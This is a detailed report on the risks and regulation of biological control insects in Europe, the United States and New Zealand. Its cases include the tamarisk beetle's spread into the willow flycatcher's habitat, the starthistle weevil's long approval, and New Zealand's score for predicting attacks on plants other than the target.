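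The experiments are strong evidence that the fly could eliminate a local group of silk moths in the 1990s. The claim that it caused the regional decline is plausible but unproven. Claims of extinction need even more caution. In Hawaii, critics blamed parasitoids released between 1895 and 1960 for the disappearance of 14 native moths in the genus *Omiodes*. Researchers have since found one of the genus's missing species alive, according to *Modeling the Habitat Retreat of the Rediscovered Endemic Hawaiian Moth Omiodes continuatalis*.

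The benefits of releasing *Compsilura* are also uncertain. In a ten-year study of wild gypsy moths, the fly never killed more than 20% of them and did not kill a larger share when they were abundant. It killed a much larger share in small plots that researchers had stocked with gypsy moth eggs, perhaps because flies gathered there from the surrounding forest. Elkinton and colleagues later linked the fly to the decline of the browntail moth, another invasive pest, so releasing it may have helped substantially against that species.

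### The harlequin ladybird and European rules

People have released the harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, an Asian predator, against aphids for both permanent and augmentative control. In augmentative control, growers repeatedly release mass-reared insects without expecting them to establish. Some establish anyway, including species that escape from greenhouses. In *Exotic biological control agents*, Hajek, Hurley and colleagues describe the harlequin as a household nuisance in Europe and North America that also damages fruit and taints wine when it gets into the grapes.

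The main ecological concern is that native ladybirds have declined where the harlequin has spread. It eats their young and competes with them for aphids. But the decline in farm fields may be partly due to native ladybirds moving elsewhere. In Utah, native species nearly vanished from alfalfa fields after another foreign ladybird, the seven-spot, arrived and aphid numbers fell. When the entomologist Evans raised aphid numbers to their earlier density, the native ladybirds came back. The harlequin could be more harmful than the seven-spot, and researchers know relatively little about how either affects native ladybirds in natural habitats.

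European specialists responded to such problems mainly with guidance. In 2006 van Lenteren and colleagues proposed a method for ranking the risks of agents used against insects and mites. Two years later EPPO and the International Organization for Biological and Integrated Control formed a joint panel on assessing and regulating agents. EPPO now publishes standards on importing and releasing agents, and a list of agents already used in its region with no adverse effects or only acceptable ones. Countries can apply a simpler procedure to agents on the list.

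Binding law is much patchier. *The utilization of biological control against regulated pests in the EPPO region* (Tanner, Bluemel and colleagues, 2025) explains that no EU regulation specifically covers invertebrate agents. The pesticide regulation covers microorganisms and viruses, while the laws on invasive species and plant health can restrict an insect but were not designed to assess it as an agent. A 2022 study found that 15 of the 27 member states had their own rules for invertebrate agents, three were developing them, and nine had no specific process.

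Host testing is still less developed for agents that eat insects than for agents that eat weeds. EPPO published a standard on testing agents used against invasive plants in 2023, but in early 2025 it was only planning an equivalent for agents used against invertebrate pests.

### Choosing which insects to test

In 1982 New Zealand released *Microctonus aethiopoides*, a parasitoid wasp, against a weevil that damages lucerne. Researchers had first tested the wasp on some non-target species, but it has since attacked several others they had not tested. Even well-run tests on the species they chose could not have revealed this danger.

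New Zealand researchers later developed a computer tool, PRONTI (Priority Ranking of Non-Target Invertebrates), to make the choice more systematic. It combines a database of the country's invertebrates with a model that scores each species on five criteria:

1. **Hazard:** how likely the agent is to be able to attack the species, based partly on how closely it is related to the pest.
2. **Exposure:** whether the agent and the species are likely to meet, for instance because they share a habitat.
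3. **Ecological impact:** how well the species could withstand attack, and how important it is in the food web.
4. **Value:** its economic, social and cultural importance.
5. **Testability:** whether researchers can obtain it and keep it in captivity.

The model multiplies hazard by exposure to get a risk score, then adjusts the score for the species' ability to withstand attack. The remaining criteria also affect the species' rank. A rare species might have a high risk score but rank low because nobody can rear it, so a low rank does not necessarily mean that a species is safe.

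Barratt, Todd and Malone (2016), in *Selecting non-target species for arthropod biological control agent host range testing*, ran the PRONTI tool on the wasp *Microctonus* as if it had not yet been released. They found that several species the wasp has attacked in the field ranked highly, and concluded that the tool might have led to better predictions.

This is encouraging, but ranking the right species is easier once the outcome is known. The tool's users can change the weight of each question, and for *Microctonus* they doubled the weight of sharing a habitat with the pest because of the risk to species living there. A fairer test would fix the weights before anyone knew which species the agent attacked, then count both misses and successes.

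Withers, Todd and colleagues came closer to this in *Comparing traditional methods of test species selection with the PRONTI tool*, where they used the tool before the host tests were complete. The agent was *Eadya daenerys*, a parasitoid wasp proposed against a beetle that damages eucalyptus trees in New Zealand. Using the traditional method, researchers had started with 153 beetles. They narrowed these to ten by removing those without leaf-feeding larvae in spring, when the wasp is active, and giving priority to native beetles more than about five millimetres long.

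PRONTI's top 20 included seven of the nine species compared from the traditional list. The other 13 were little-known native beetles whose larvae are thought to feed on roots. The pest's larvae feed on leaves, so the wasp may never encounter the larvae of these beetles. PRONTI's choices might therefore be too cautious, or the traditional filter might rely too heavily on guesses about poorly studied insects. Comparing the lists cannot settle this, but PRONTI at least records why it includes or leaves out each species.

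### Are newer agents more specialised?

van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, classified 158 parasitoid species introduced from 1985 to 2015 by the breadth of their known hosts.

| Known host range | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| A family or broader | 50% | 40% | 12% |

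The rest had an intermediate host range or, in 11 to 12% of cases each decade, could not be classified because there was too little information. Most of the change came after 2005 from agents limited to one genus, since the share limited to a single species fell slightly from the second decade to the third.

The trend probably reflects a real change in which agents people choose, but recent agents could also look more specialised than they are because researchers have had less time to discover their additional hosts. The figures also cover only what the parasitoids can attack, not how much damage they do.

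There is little evidence about how much damage these agents have done. Hajek and colleagues cite a finding that 16% of 313 parasitoids introduced to North America at least occasionally attacked non-target insects. They also cite a worldwide review that found measured effects on native biodiversity for only eight of the more than 2,000 agents introduced against insects and mites. They argue that serious harm is rare and comes mostly from old releases, but they acknowledge that researchers have seldom looked for harm properly. The eight cases are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the base rate.

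New Zealand recently went further than earlier practice by assessing an agent before its target pest had arrived. *Trissolcus japonicus* is a wasp that develops in the eggs of the brown marmorated stink bug, a crop pest. Growers' groups applied for approval, researchers tested the wasp's safety in quarantine, and officials notified conservation agencies and Māori organisations. The regulator approved the wasp's release on condition that a population of the stink bug is detected first. Early approval avoids a choice between rushing the tests and letting an invader spread, but the test results can't be compared with an outcome in New Zealand until the wasp is released there.

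### Does a narrower host range mean less risk?

Some ecologists argue that a fairly specialised agent can endanger a particular native species more than a broad generalist can. The agent can become very numerous by feeding on an abundant pest, then also attack the pest's few native relatives. Ecologists call this apparent competition because the native species declines as the pest thrives, even if the two never compete directly.

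Suppose a specialist parasitoid and a generalist one each make 10,000 attacks a year. The specialist attacks the pest 9,500 times and one native butterfly species 500 times. The generalist attacks the pest 5,000 times and each of 100 native species 50 times. The butterfly species suffers ten times as many attacks from the specialist as any native species does from the generalist.

The parasitoid wasp *Cotesia glomerata* attacks both an abundant cabbage pest and a related native butterfly, and researchers have linked the wasp to the butterfly's shrinking range. The Chinese mantis, which arrived in North America by accident, eats many kinds of insects, but field experiments found mostly weak effects on each.

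The argument is a good reason to distrust a simple count of host species, but a much weaker reason to release generalists. In the invented example, the generalist still makes ten times as many attacks on native insects in total, and real generalists do not spread their attacks evenly. *Compsilura* attacks at least 180 species, yet it killed most of the silk moth caterpillars in the Massachusetts experiment. Abundant hosts can also keep a generalist numerous after a rare host has declined, so the rare host may get little relief.

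The risk from a specialist depends on where people release it, as the cactus moth's contrasting records in Australia and Florida show. An agent that attacks only one genus is safest where that genus has no native species. If there are native species, a regulator can test each one, which is impossible for the hundreds of species that a generalist might attack.

Even an agent that attacks only the pest can affect other species indirectly. The thistle weevil, for example, has reduced native flies by eating the thistle seeds they depend on. Van Driesche and Hoddle note that ordinary host-range tests cannot detect this kind of competition. To predict it, researchers would need to know which other species use the same food, and nobody knows this for most native insects.

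## United States approvals and the tamarisk beetle

Host-range tests measure what an agent will eat, so they don't detect harm to animals that depend on the target weed. Tamarisk, or saltcedar, is a foreign tree that has spread along rivers across the American West. The US government released leaf beetles to control it, and the beetles kept to tamarisk, as expected. But they also reached rivers where an endangered songbird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, nests in tamarisk. Officials had considered this danger before the first release, because US law requires a separate review for endangered species. That review relied on incorrect forecasts of where the beetles would spread.

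### Steps to a release permit

Releasing a foreign insect against a weed in the United States requires a permit from APHIS. Hinz and colleagues describe a process that draws on several laws, none of them specific to biological control. The table shows the main steps, with dates for the yellow starthistle weevil, mostly from USDA's 2019 assessment.

| Step | Legal basis | Starthistle weevil |
|---|---|---|
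| Import into quarantine for testing | Plant Protection Act of 2000 | USDA studied it in California from 2001 |
| Petition to the Technical Advisory Group | APHIS convenes the group for advice | Group recommended release in September 2006 |
| Consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service | Endangered Species Act of 1973 | Service agreed in May 2008 |
| Consultation with Native American tribes | Executive Order 13175 | APHIS wrote to tribes in six states in August 2008 |
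| Environmental assessment | National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 | Draft in March 2009, final version in August 2019 |
| Federal release permit | Plant Protection Act | APHIS refused at first, then approved in 2019 |
| State approval, where required | State law | First release in California in 2020 |

APHIS takes four to six weeks to issue a permit to bring an insect into a high-security quarantine laboratory, according to UF/IFAS. Researchers can send the Technical Advisory Group a list of the plants they intend to test and get comments before they begin. After the tests, they submit a petition that covers the insect's host range, its expected effect on the weed and any harm it might do. The group's members represent 17 agencies, countries and organisations, including Canada and Mexico. The group recommends for or against release, but APHIS does not have to follow its advice.

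APHIS must also assess whether the release could affect any listed threatened or endangered species. If it concludes that harm is unlikely and the Fish and Wildlife Service agrees, the consultation can end there. Otherwise the Service prepares a formal opinion on whether the release would jeopardise the species. The environmental assessment covers effects more broadly. If APHIS finds no significant impact, it can issue the permit; otherwise it must prepare a fuller environmental impact statement.

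A federal permit covers all 48 mainland states, but iBiocontrol notes that some states require their own approval. California at least initially refused three of the five agents in Hinz and colleagues' study.

These laws make it easier to stop a release than to justify one. APHIS must refuse a permit if it has cause to believe that an agent endangers US agriculture or a listed species. Hinz and colleagues report that the agency has no mandate to weigh this risk against the agent's benefits. The Plant Protection Act also gives no guidance on how to measure risks to crops.

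Undark's November 2025 article *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* reports that testing and permitting take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. Researchers complained to the magazine about long delays, changing requirements and inconsistent decisions. But approval can be fairly quick in an emergency. In 2005 a foreign gall wasp reached Hawaii and began killing the native wiliwili tree. By 2008 researchers had permission to release another wasp, whose young eat the gall wasp's larvae. The insect ecologist Mark Wright thinks the tree might otherwise be extinct by now.

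### A forecast based on latitude

USDA began research on the biological control of tamarisk in 1986 and chose *Diorhabda*, a group of closely related leaf beetles that strip the tree's leaves and can kill it through repeated defoliation. The first release was due in June 1995, but that year the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the flycatcher as endangered. The bird once nested mainly in willows and other native shrubs (Edwards and Woodhouse, 2026), but it now also uses tamarisk thickets.

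*Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, a 2017 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, gives the fullest account of what followed. To get the Service's agreement, USDA promised to keep its sites at least 200 miles from tamarisk where flycatchers nested. It also dropped sites in Arizona and southern Nevada, and agreed to watch the beetles in field cages for a year before releasing them. The cages went up in 1999, and open releases began in 2000.

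The Service was already worried that the beetles might travel fast or survive south of latitude 37°N, the border between Utah and Arizona. Early monitoring eased the second worry, because beetles released further south did not survive, probably because of day length. The beetles stop breeding and prepare for winter when late-summer days become short enough. Summer days are shorter in the south, so beetles adapted to the north would stop breeding too early there.

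In August 2005 APHIS began a larger programme in 13 states, with 48 sites where beetles could multiply for further distribution. APHIS assumed in its assessment that the beetles would spread slowly and could not survive south of 37°N, and that the flycatcher did not nest much further north than that. The Service had asked for a contingency plan in case the beetles spread faster. USDA agreed to develop a mitigation plan if monitoring showed it was needed. But when the Service approved the programme, it said that landowners and land managers would be solely responsible for dealing with unanticipated effects.

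### How the beetles reached the flycatcher

Utah state and local officials carried the beetles to the flycatcher's habitat. They collected them from a research site at Delta, in central Utah, and released them near St George, a city almost exactly on the 37th parallel. O'Meara and Crowe's *Comparison of SWFL Habitat between Areas Occupied by Tamarisk Beetle* dates the introduction to 2006. The court order suggests an earlier release as well, since it cites one at St George as the reason USDA left Utah out of the 2005 programme.

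By 2008 the beetles were defoliating tamarisk widely along the Virgin River at St George and moving downstream. That September, USDA learned that they had reached land legally designated as critical habitat for the flycatcher. Five months later, at a conference in Reno, USDA staff heard that beetles were breeding as far south as 32°N, about 550 kilometres beyond the supposed limit. SWCA, a consultancy that has studied the flycatcher, reports that beetles now live along the lower Colorado River from the Grand Canyon to Lake Mohave.

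The latitude forecast failed for at least two reasons. The 2005 assessment did not distinguish properly between strains of beetle, and one from Crete coped better with southern conditions than one from Asia. The Asian beetles also evolved. According to *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, they now wait for shorter days before they stop breeding, which matches their breeding to the southern seasons. The early monitoring may therefore have been accurate for the beetles USDA released, but it poorly predicted how their descendants would behave.

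The seasonal timing of tamarisk beetles evolved within about a decade of their release. Critics of biological control often worry that an agent will evolve to feed on new plants, but researchers still describe these beetles as highly specialised on tamarisk, which has no native species in North America.

### Lawsuits and the end of the programme

The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, sued APHIS in March 2009 for failing to reopen its consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service. In June the group announced in *Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program* (2009) that the lawsuit had forced APHIS to re-evaluate the programme.

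APHIS ended the programme in June 2010. In *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar*, Dowdy (2010) told state officials that the agency had cancelled all permits to release the beetles or move them between states, and warned of penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The ban also disrupted research. *High Country News* describes the ecologist Dudley dismantling part of a beetle study that had run for more than a decade.

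APHIS considered eradicating the released beetles but judged that this would be expensive, unlikely to work and probably harmful to other species. It also had little control over further spread, because its authority covers only movement between states. According to its *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019), people in some states were still moving beetles locally nine years after the ban. A similar gap in oversight had let agencies spread the *Larinus* weevil onto native thistles.

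The Center and its allies sued again in 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit filed to protect endangered southwestern willow flycatcher* reports that they wanted APHIS to develop and fund a plan for replacing the dying tamarisk with native willows and cottonwoods. The court rejected four of their five claims, including that APHIS had broken the law by ending the programme without making sure the bird was safe. In 2016 the court upheld the remaining claim, that the agency had neglected its duty to run programmes that help endangered species recover.

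In 2018 the court ordered APHIS to propose such a programme. The agency's plan, published a year later, includes funding for habitat projects and monitoring of the beetles' effects. But APHIS cannot make anyone change how they use land or water, so it depends on willing partners. The remedy came about a decade after the beetles reached the bird's critical habitat.

### What happened to the bird

In 2009, defoliation at St George began just as the flycatchers started nesting. Audubon Southwest reports that 13 of the 15 nests in the defoliated area failed, a much higher rate than at other sites. This is worrying, but the sample is small, so the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 60% to 98%. Some nests also fail every year for reasons unrelated to beetles.

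*Tamarisk biocontrol using tamarisk beetles* simulated the longer-term effect on breeding birds, using the timing of defoliation and data on how many young the flycatchers raised. It concluded that the effects would probably vary between species and between populations of the same species. This seems reasonable, because some flycatchers nest in stands with plenty of native trees, while others have little except tamarisk. Field researchers later compared sites with different vegetation along the Virgin River. Their main finding is the paper's title, *Tamarisk biocontrol alters bird community composition*.

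The flycatcher's prospects depend largely on what replaces the tamarisk. In its 1999 assessment, USDA had identified the risk that beetles would kill the trees faster than native plants could grow back. If willows do return, the flycatcher could eventually be better off than it was in tamarisk, but a small population may not survive a long gap without good nesting sites. The bird's official recovery plan already emphasised restoring native habitat before the beetles arrived.

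The evidence that the beetles seriously harmed flycatchers at St George in 2009 is fairly strong. The beetles' effect on the whole subspecies is much less certain, partly because habitat loss was already the main cause of its decline. Utah's wildlife agency was still monitoring flycatchers along the Virgin River in 2025.

### Gall flies that fed deer mice

The tamarisk beetles put the flycatcher at risk by controlling their target. An agent can also cause indirect harm when it fails to control its target and remains abundant. Starting in the 1970s, entomologists in North America released two European gall flies against spotted knapweed, a weed of pastures and rangeland. Their larvae spend the winter in the plant's flower heads. The flies reduced the number of seeds, but both they and the knapweed stayed common in many places.

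Deer mice eat the larvae as extra food in winter. In 2006 the ecologists Pearson and Callaway reported that mice testing positive for Sin Nombre hantavirus were more than three times as abundant where the flies supplied this food. The virus can kill people who catch it from mice. The study did not measure human cases, so the risk to people is plausible but unproven.

More plant tests would not have revealed this problem, because the flies attacked only knapweeds. Someone would have had to ask which animals might eat the flies, and how abundant they would remain if they failed to control the weed. Strong and Pemberton wanted applicants to show that an agent was likely to be effective, and the gall flies are a good argument for that requirement. But effectiveness is hard to predict before release, and indirect effects can spread through a food web in too many ways for researchers to check them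 all.

### Five agents that would probably fail today

Hinz and colleagues think US regulators now refuse too many safe agents. The table gives the details of their five cases.

| Agent and first US release | Result or prediction from tests | Field record by 2014 | Likely reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| St John's wort beetle, 1945 | Later tests found development on ornamental and native relatives | Attacked an ornamental and a native plant, but the native stayed common | Ornamental plant |
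| Bindweed gall mite, 1989 | Reproduced on all nine related native species tested, two of them federally protected | No attack reported on these plants, nearly all of which grow only in California, where the state refused the mite | Protected plants |
| Loosestrife beetles, 1992 | Limited feeding expected on two native relatives | Brief feeding on both, and on two unrelated plants during outbreaks | Crepe myrtle, an ornamental |
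| Dalmatian toadflax weevil, 1996 | Expected to develop only on toadflaxes | No attack reported on native plants | A native plant endangered in Ohio |
| Tropical soda apple beetle, 2003 | Attack on eggplant judged highly unlikely | None reported | Eggplant |

Biological control sometimes brought very large benefits. St John's wort covered more than 800,000 hectares of California before the St John's wort beetle arrived, and biological control reduced the weed to less than 1% of that area. This saved the state's agriculture more than $20 million between 1953 and 1959.

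Hinz and colleagues say that predictions were accurate or too pessimistic for the three agents with good field data. That is mostly fair, although nobody predicted that the loosestrife beetles would feed on two unrelated plants. The toadflax weevil is a less convincing example. The original tests used mainly cut shoots, and later tests with potted plants showed that the weevil could develop on two native species outside the toadflax genus. The prediction was therefore wrong about what the weevil could eat, although no one has reported damage in the field.

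An actual refusal is probably better evidence of overcaution than these hypothetical ones. Researchers proposed another beetle, *Gratiana graminea*, against tropical soda apple. In tests it laid an average of 86 eggs on the weed and 0.1 on eggplant, and its larvae did not develop on eggplant. It therefore looked safer for eggplant than the beetle APHIS had already approved, some of whose larvae matured on the crop. The Technical Advisory Group nonetheless recommended against it.

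Under a rule that focuses on damage to individual plants, regulators can also miss a benefit to the same species. In 1999, 87% of the plants in one population of a native spurge had damage from flea beetles released against leafy spurge, a related plant. More than a third of the heavily damaged plants died. By 2002, leafy spurge had fallen from over half of the ground cover to less than 6%, and the native population had grown from 31 plants to 542, fewer than 3% of which had feeding damage. One population is not enough to generalise from, but a regulator who considered only the early damage would have misjudged the beetles' effect on this one.

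### The starthistle weevil's long approval

Entomologists first collected the starthistle weevil, *Ceratapion basicorne*, in Turkey in 1984 as a possible agent, according to UC Weed Science. The Technical Advisory Group supported its release in 2006, and the draft environmental assessment of 2009 drew one public comment, which raised no specific issue about the weevil. APHIS then rejected the weevil, apparently between 2009 and 2014, because it "may negatively impact" safflower.

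The refusal surprised researchers because, under the advisory group's own manual, reviewers should consider how an insect behaves in the field. The weevil can develop on safflower in confinement, but field surveys in Turkey gave no sign of this. At two sites where it was the only weevil of its family, it infested 48 to 98% of starthistle plants and no safflower. At another site, where related weevils were present, insects had infested 8 to 34% of the safflower. None of the 19 insects researchers could identify from those plants was *Ceratapion basicorne*.

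Nineteen insects are too few to rule out occasional attacks on safflower. But their results, the open-field experiments and the lack of any record of the weevil as a safflower pest in Europe or Asia together make serious damage to the crop unlikely. USDA's 2019 assessment concluded that the weevil was safe for safflower. It does not mention the earlier refusal, so the reason for the change is unclear. Researchers had completed two more open-field experiments since the petition, which probably helped.

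The tests on native thistles were also much better than those for the thistle weevil in the 1960s. Researchers tested federally protected American thistles directly, and no larvae developed on them. Adults ate less than 0.1% of the leaf area even when they had nothing else to eat.

APHIS announced its approval of the weevil in September 2019 (*Notice of Availability of an Environmental Assessment*, 2019), 13 years after the advisory group's recommendation. Moran (2022) lists releases at one Californian site a year from 2020 to 2022, in the Central Valley, the Sierra foothills and the coastal mountains. The weevil is slow to breed for release because it has only one generation a year (Park and Smith, 2020, *Biocontrol of yellow starthistle*). Park and Smith were trying to shorten its dormancy to get more.

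The weevil is approved in the United States but not in Canada, according to iBiocontrol's *Yellow starthistle rosette weevil Ceratapion basicorne*. Little public evidence is still available on whether it has established or is reducing starthistle. Barker (2024), in *Climate matching models for Ceratapion basicorne*, found suitable climates in parts of California, the Pacific Northwest and Utah, but noted that researchers know little about the conditions the weevil needs.

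#### What the delay cost

The cost of waiting is hard to estimate. Roughly, it is

years of delay × annual damage from the weed × share of damage the agent would have prevented

The delay is known, but the other two terms are very uncertain. USDA's assessment puts the total benefit of controlling starthistle in California at $40 million if an invasion lowers the value of uninfested rangeland by $1 an acre, and at $1.41 billion if it lowers it by $50. Both figures assume control works statewide.

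The weevil would probably achieve much less than that. It does not kill starthistle directly, and in a greenhouse its larvae reduced plant size by at most 23%. USDA expects it to do more damage in the field, where plants compete for water and light, but only about a third of weed programmes worldwide succeed. However, starthistle's area in California grew by 81% between 1985 and 2002, so an agent that arrives late may face a much larger infestation. The delay probably did real harm, but most of the damage from starthistle would have happened even without it.

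### Why past successes are weak evidence for a looser rule

One could object that Hinz and colleagues chose their cases with hindsight, leaving out the thistle weevil because it had harmed native plants. Under today's rules, regulators would presumably reject the thistle weevil too, and they would be right to do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators once approved 20 agents that would fail today, and that five of them later harmed native species. A researcher could still pick five real successes from the other 15, and those cases would not show that a quarter of the agents had done harm. To judge a looser rule fairly, researchers would have to apply it to every agent from some period, using only the evidence available before release, and count the harmful agents it let through.

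Hinz and colleagues want regulators to give more weight to open-field tests, compare risks with benefits, and require permit holders to publish what happens after release, rather than simply accept more risk. The thistle weevil shows the danger of relying too much on an agent's host preferences, although its European field records should also have alerted a careful reviewer.

Better monitoring may be the most useful of the three proposals, since many claims that an agent is safe rest on a lack of reported damage. US release permits already require monitoring, but it is often unclear how much takes place. The biological control researcher George Heimpel told Undark that money is easier to find while a species is still a pest than after an agent has controlled it. New Zealand has paid for nationwide surveys of its weed agents. Quentin Paynter, who works on weed control there, says the surveys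 found no major damage to crops or native species, but found occasional attacks that helped researchers improve their tests.

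## New Zealand's approval law and its risk threshold

New Zealand's regulator has to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks, which US law does not ask APHIS to do. An insect can develop on a plant in a cage but never attack it outdoors, a problem that delayed the starthistle weevil. New Zealand researchers compared laboratory results with surveys of released agents to find out how well an insect must perform on a plant in tests before it attacks that plant in the field. The regulator has accepted the resulting threshold as evidence. In 2016 it approved a beetle that could complete its development on native plants, because the beetle had done much worse on them than on the weed.

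### How the 1996 Act decides

The *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* covers any species that was not in New Zealand immediately before 29 July 1998. Anyone who wants to release one must apply to the Environmental Protection Authority (EPA). Applicants are often the people who want the weed gone. According to the EPA's *EPA seeks submissions on agents to control tutsan* (2015), the Tutsan Action Group applied to release two insects against tutsan, a shrub that threatens hill country farming.

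The applicant must identify the organism, describe all its possible adverse effects on the environment, and explain how it is related to other organisms in New Zealand. The application must also cover any organisms that would inevitably come with the agent and any earlier decisions by certain other governments. Landcare Research's *Applications to release biocontrol agents* adds that applicants must consult relevant Māori groups before they apply.

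The Act has a quick route for low-risk organisms, but classical biological control agents can hardly use it. To qualify, an organism must be highly unlikely to form a self-sustaining population, and an agent is meant to form one. Agents therefore go through the full assessment, which has two stages.

The agent must first meet minimum standards, and no benefit can make up for failing them. The EPA must refuse an agent that is likely to significantly displace a native species within its natural habitat, or to significantly damage natural habitats, human health or the country's genetic diversity. It must also refuse an organism that causes disease or lives as a parasite, unless that is the purpose of the release, as it is with a rust fungus or a parasitoid.

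The EPA may approve an agent that passes if its positive effects outweigh its adverse effects. It must also consider how easy it would be to eradicate the agent if it established an undesirable population, and take account of the need for caution where the science is uncertain. It can refuse an application that contains too little information to assess the harm.

The word "significant" gives the EPA considerable discretion. It can accept occasional feeding on a native plant if the plant is unlikely to be displaced and the benefits outweigh the harm. Those benefits can include protecting native plants. In February 2026, for example, the EPA approved a leaf beetle to control Chilean flame creeper, a weed that smothers native vegetation. 1News' *Meet the unassuming beetle conscripted to fight Chilean flame creeper* (2026) reports that an independent committee made the decision after public consultation,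 and that the applicant supplied the risk assessment.

The Act does not specify how to compare a farmer's savings with damage to a native shrub. It leaves that to a separate methodology, which must cover both monetary and non-monetary costs and benefits. Nobody can challenge a decision on the grounds that the methodology is inadequate. Two committees could therefore lawfully reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

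Quentin Paynter, the weed researcher who described New Zealand's surveys to Undark, calls the system "exemplary" in Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* because it weighs benefits as well as risks. Landcare Research tests many of the agents, so it has an interest in a system that approves them. But the regulatory costs do seem modest. Landcare Research puts them at 15% of the $364,550 needed to get a completely new agent approved, or 39% of the $138,300 needed when other countries have already done much of the work, which is about $54,000 in either case.

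### Few duties after release

The EPA cannot attach controls to a full approval, so it cannot make monitoring a condition. Whoever releases the agent must normally tell the EPA within a month. The approval lapses if nobody releases the agent within five years, unless the EPA extends the deadline.

Since 2003 the EPA has also been able to approve a conditional release, with controls such as monitoring or a contingency plan. A conditional approval normally expires after five years at most, and the organism must then be disposed of unless the EPA has granted another approval. This makes the route a poor fit for an insect that is supposed to stay, because nobody could dispose of a beetle that had spread across a region's farms.

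New Zealand's good field records therefore come from surveys that the Act did not require. These surveys found that 24% of agents attacked non-target species, compared with a world average of 13%, probably because researchers looked harder.

Enviliance's *NZ Government Releases Bill for Major Amendments* reports that a Bill to amend the Act passed its first reading on 14 May 2026 and went to a select committee. Under the *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill*, the EPA could extend the deadline for a release more than once and move an agent more easily from conditional to full approval. It would also have to publish its register online, including details of release notifications. Those details would help researchers know where to look for damage, but the changes listed under monitoring and enforcement do not include a duty to survey agents after release.

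### Two predictions that failed

The surveys found two agents on plants that the tests had suggested they would not attack. One was the broom seed beetle, which eats the seeds of Scotch broom, an invasive shrub. Before its release, researchers gave the beetles a choice between broom and tree lucerne, a related introduced shrub grown for fodder. The beetles laid all their eggs on broom, but after release they attacked tree lucerne too.

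Paynter explains in *To release or not to release* that tree lucerne begins flowering before broom, so beetles that emerge early from hibernation find only tree lucerne in flower. When researchers later confined the beetles with tree lucerne alone, the beetles accepted it. The choice test had correctly measured what the beetles prefer when both plants are available, but that was the wrong situation to test. Platte thistle had the opposite problem, because it flowered at the same time as the weed.

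One of two mistakes made with the gorse pod moth concerned the timing of its generations. In southern England the moth has two generations a year. The first coincides with the spring flowering of common gorse and the second with the summer flowering of another gorse species, which is uncommon in New Zealand. Researchers hoped that in New Zealand the second generation would coincide with common gorse's autumn flowering. It did not, and moths that emerged in summer attacked other introduced legumes, such as bird's-foot trefoil.

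No-choice tests had suggested that moths from England would be highly specific to gorse. But the released moths also included some from Portugal, which later tests found to have a broader host range. A choice test could have missed this, because the Portuguese moths strongly preferred gorse to trefoil when both were available. When confined with only one of the plants, they laid about as many eggs on trefoil as on gorse.

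The practical lesson from Portugal is to release only the population that was tested. APHIS made a similar mistake when its 2005 assessment did not properly distinguish between strains of tamarisk beetle. The lesson about timing is harder to apply, because researchers have to predict when an insect will emerge in a country where it has never lived.

### A safe beetle that a strict rule would have barred

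If regulators responded to these failures by relying only on no-choice tests and refusing any agent that develops on a valued plant, they would reject some useful agents, such as the ragwort flea beetle. Its larvae could develop on a native New Zealand relative of ragwort, *Senecio wairauensis*, when they had nothing else to eat. New Zealand released the beetle in 1983 anyway. Researchers later found no evidence that it attacked the native plant in the field, and Paynter describes the programme as highly successful.

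Open-field tests could in principle separate the flea beetle from the seed beetle, but the plants that matter to New Zealand are often hard to grow abroad. Tree lucerne and many New Zealand species of *Clematis*, for example, grow poorly in the United Kingdom. So Paynter looked for more information in the laboratory results.

### Turning test results into a score

Researchers usually record how many larvae survive on each plant, but a regulator may only ask whether any did. Paynter, Fowler and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance on test and target plants in laboratory tests*, used the numbers to predict the risk of attack. The relative performance score is the agent's survival or egg-laying on the test plant divided by the same measure on the target weed. An insect has to lay eggs on a plant and its larvae have to survive there, so the two scores can be multiplied:

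combined score = (eggs on test plant ÷ eggs on weed) × (survival on test plant ÷ survival on weed)

Suppose that the leaf beetle proposed against greyspur lays 100 eggs when confined with greyspur and 10 when confined with dwarf spur. On greyspur 80% of the larvae survive, and on dwarf spur 40% do. The egg-laying score is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 and the survival score is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5, so the combined score is

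0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

In other words, a beetle confined with dwarf spur leaves 5% as many adult offspring as one confined with greyspur (4 compared with 80).

To see whether such scores predict attack, Paynter and colleagues collected test results for 23 agents released in New Zealand. They included only plants that had supported full development in a no-choice test and that grow in New Zealand, which gave 38 pairs of an agent and a plant. Field surveys and published records showed which of these plants the agents actually used. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

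probability of attack = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bR))

Here R is the score, and a and b are fitted to the records. If b is positive, the probability rises with the score along an S-shaped curve. The curve never reaches zero, so it does not give a safe cut-off on its own. The threshold is instead the lowest score at which anyone had found an attack.

| Laboratory measure | Lowest score with any attack | Lowest score with sustained attack |
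|---|---|---|
| Survival, no-choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Egg-laying, no-choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Egg-laying, choice | 0.06 | No significant relationship |
| Egg-laying, choice, without seed-feeders | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Survival × egg-laying, both no-choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

No agent attacked a plant that scored below about 0.33 on the combined no-choice measure. Survival alone gives almost the same threshold, 0.34, but multiplying the scores puts more plants below the threshold. Dwarf spur, for example, would fail on survival alone, with a score of 0.5, but would pass on the combined measure, with a score of 0.05.

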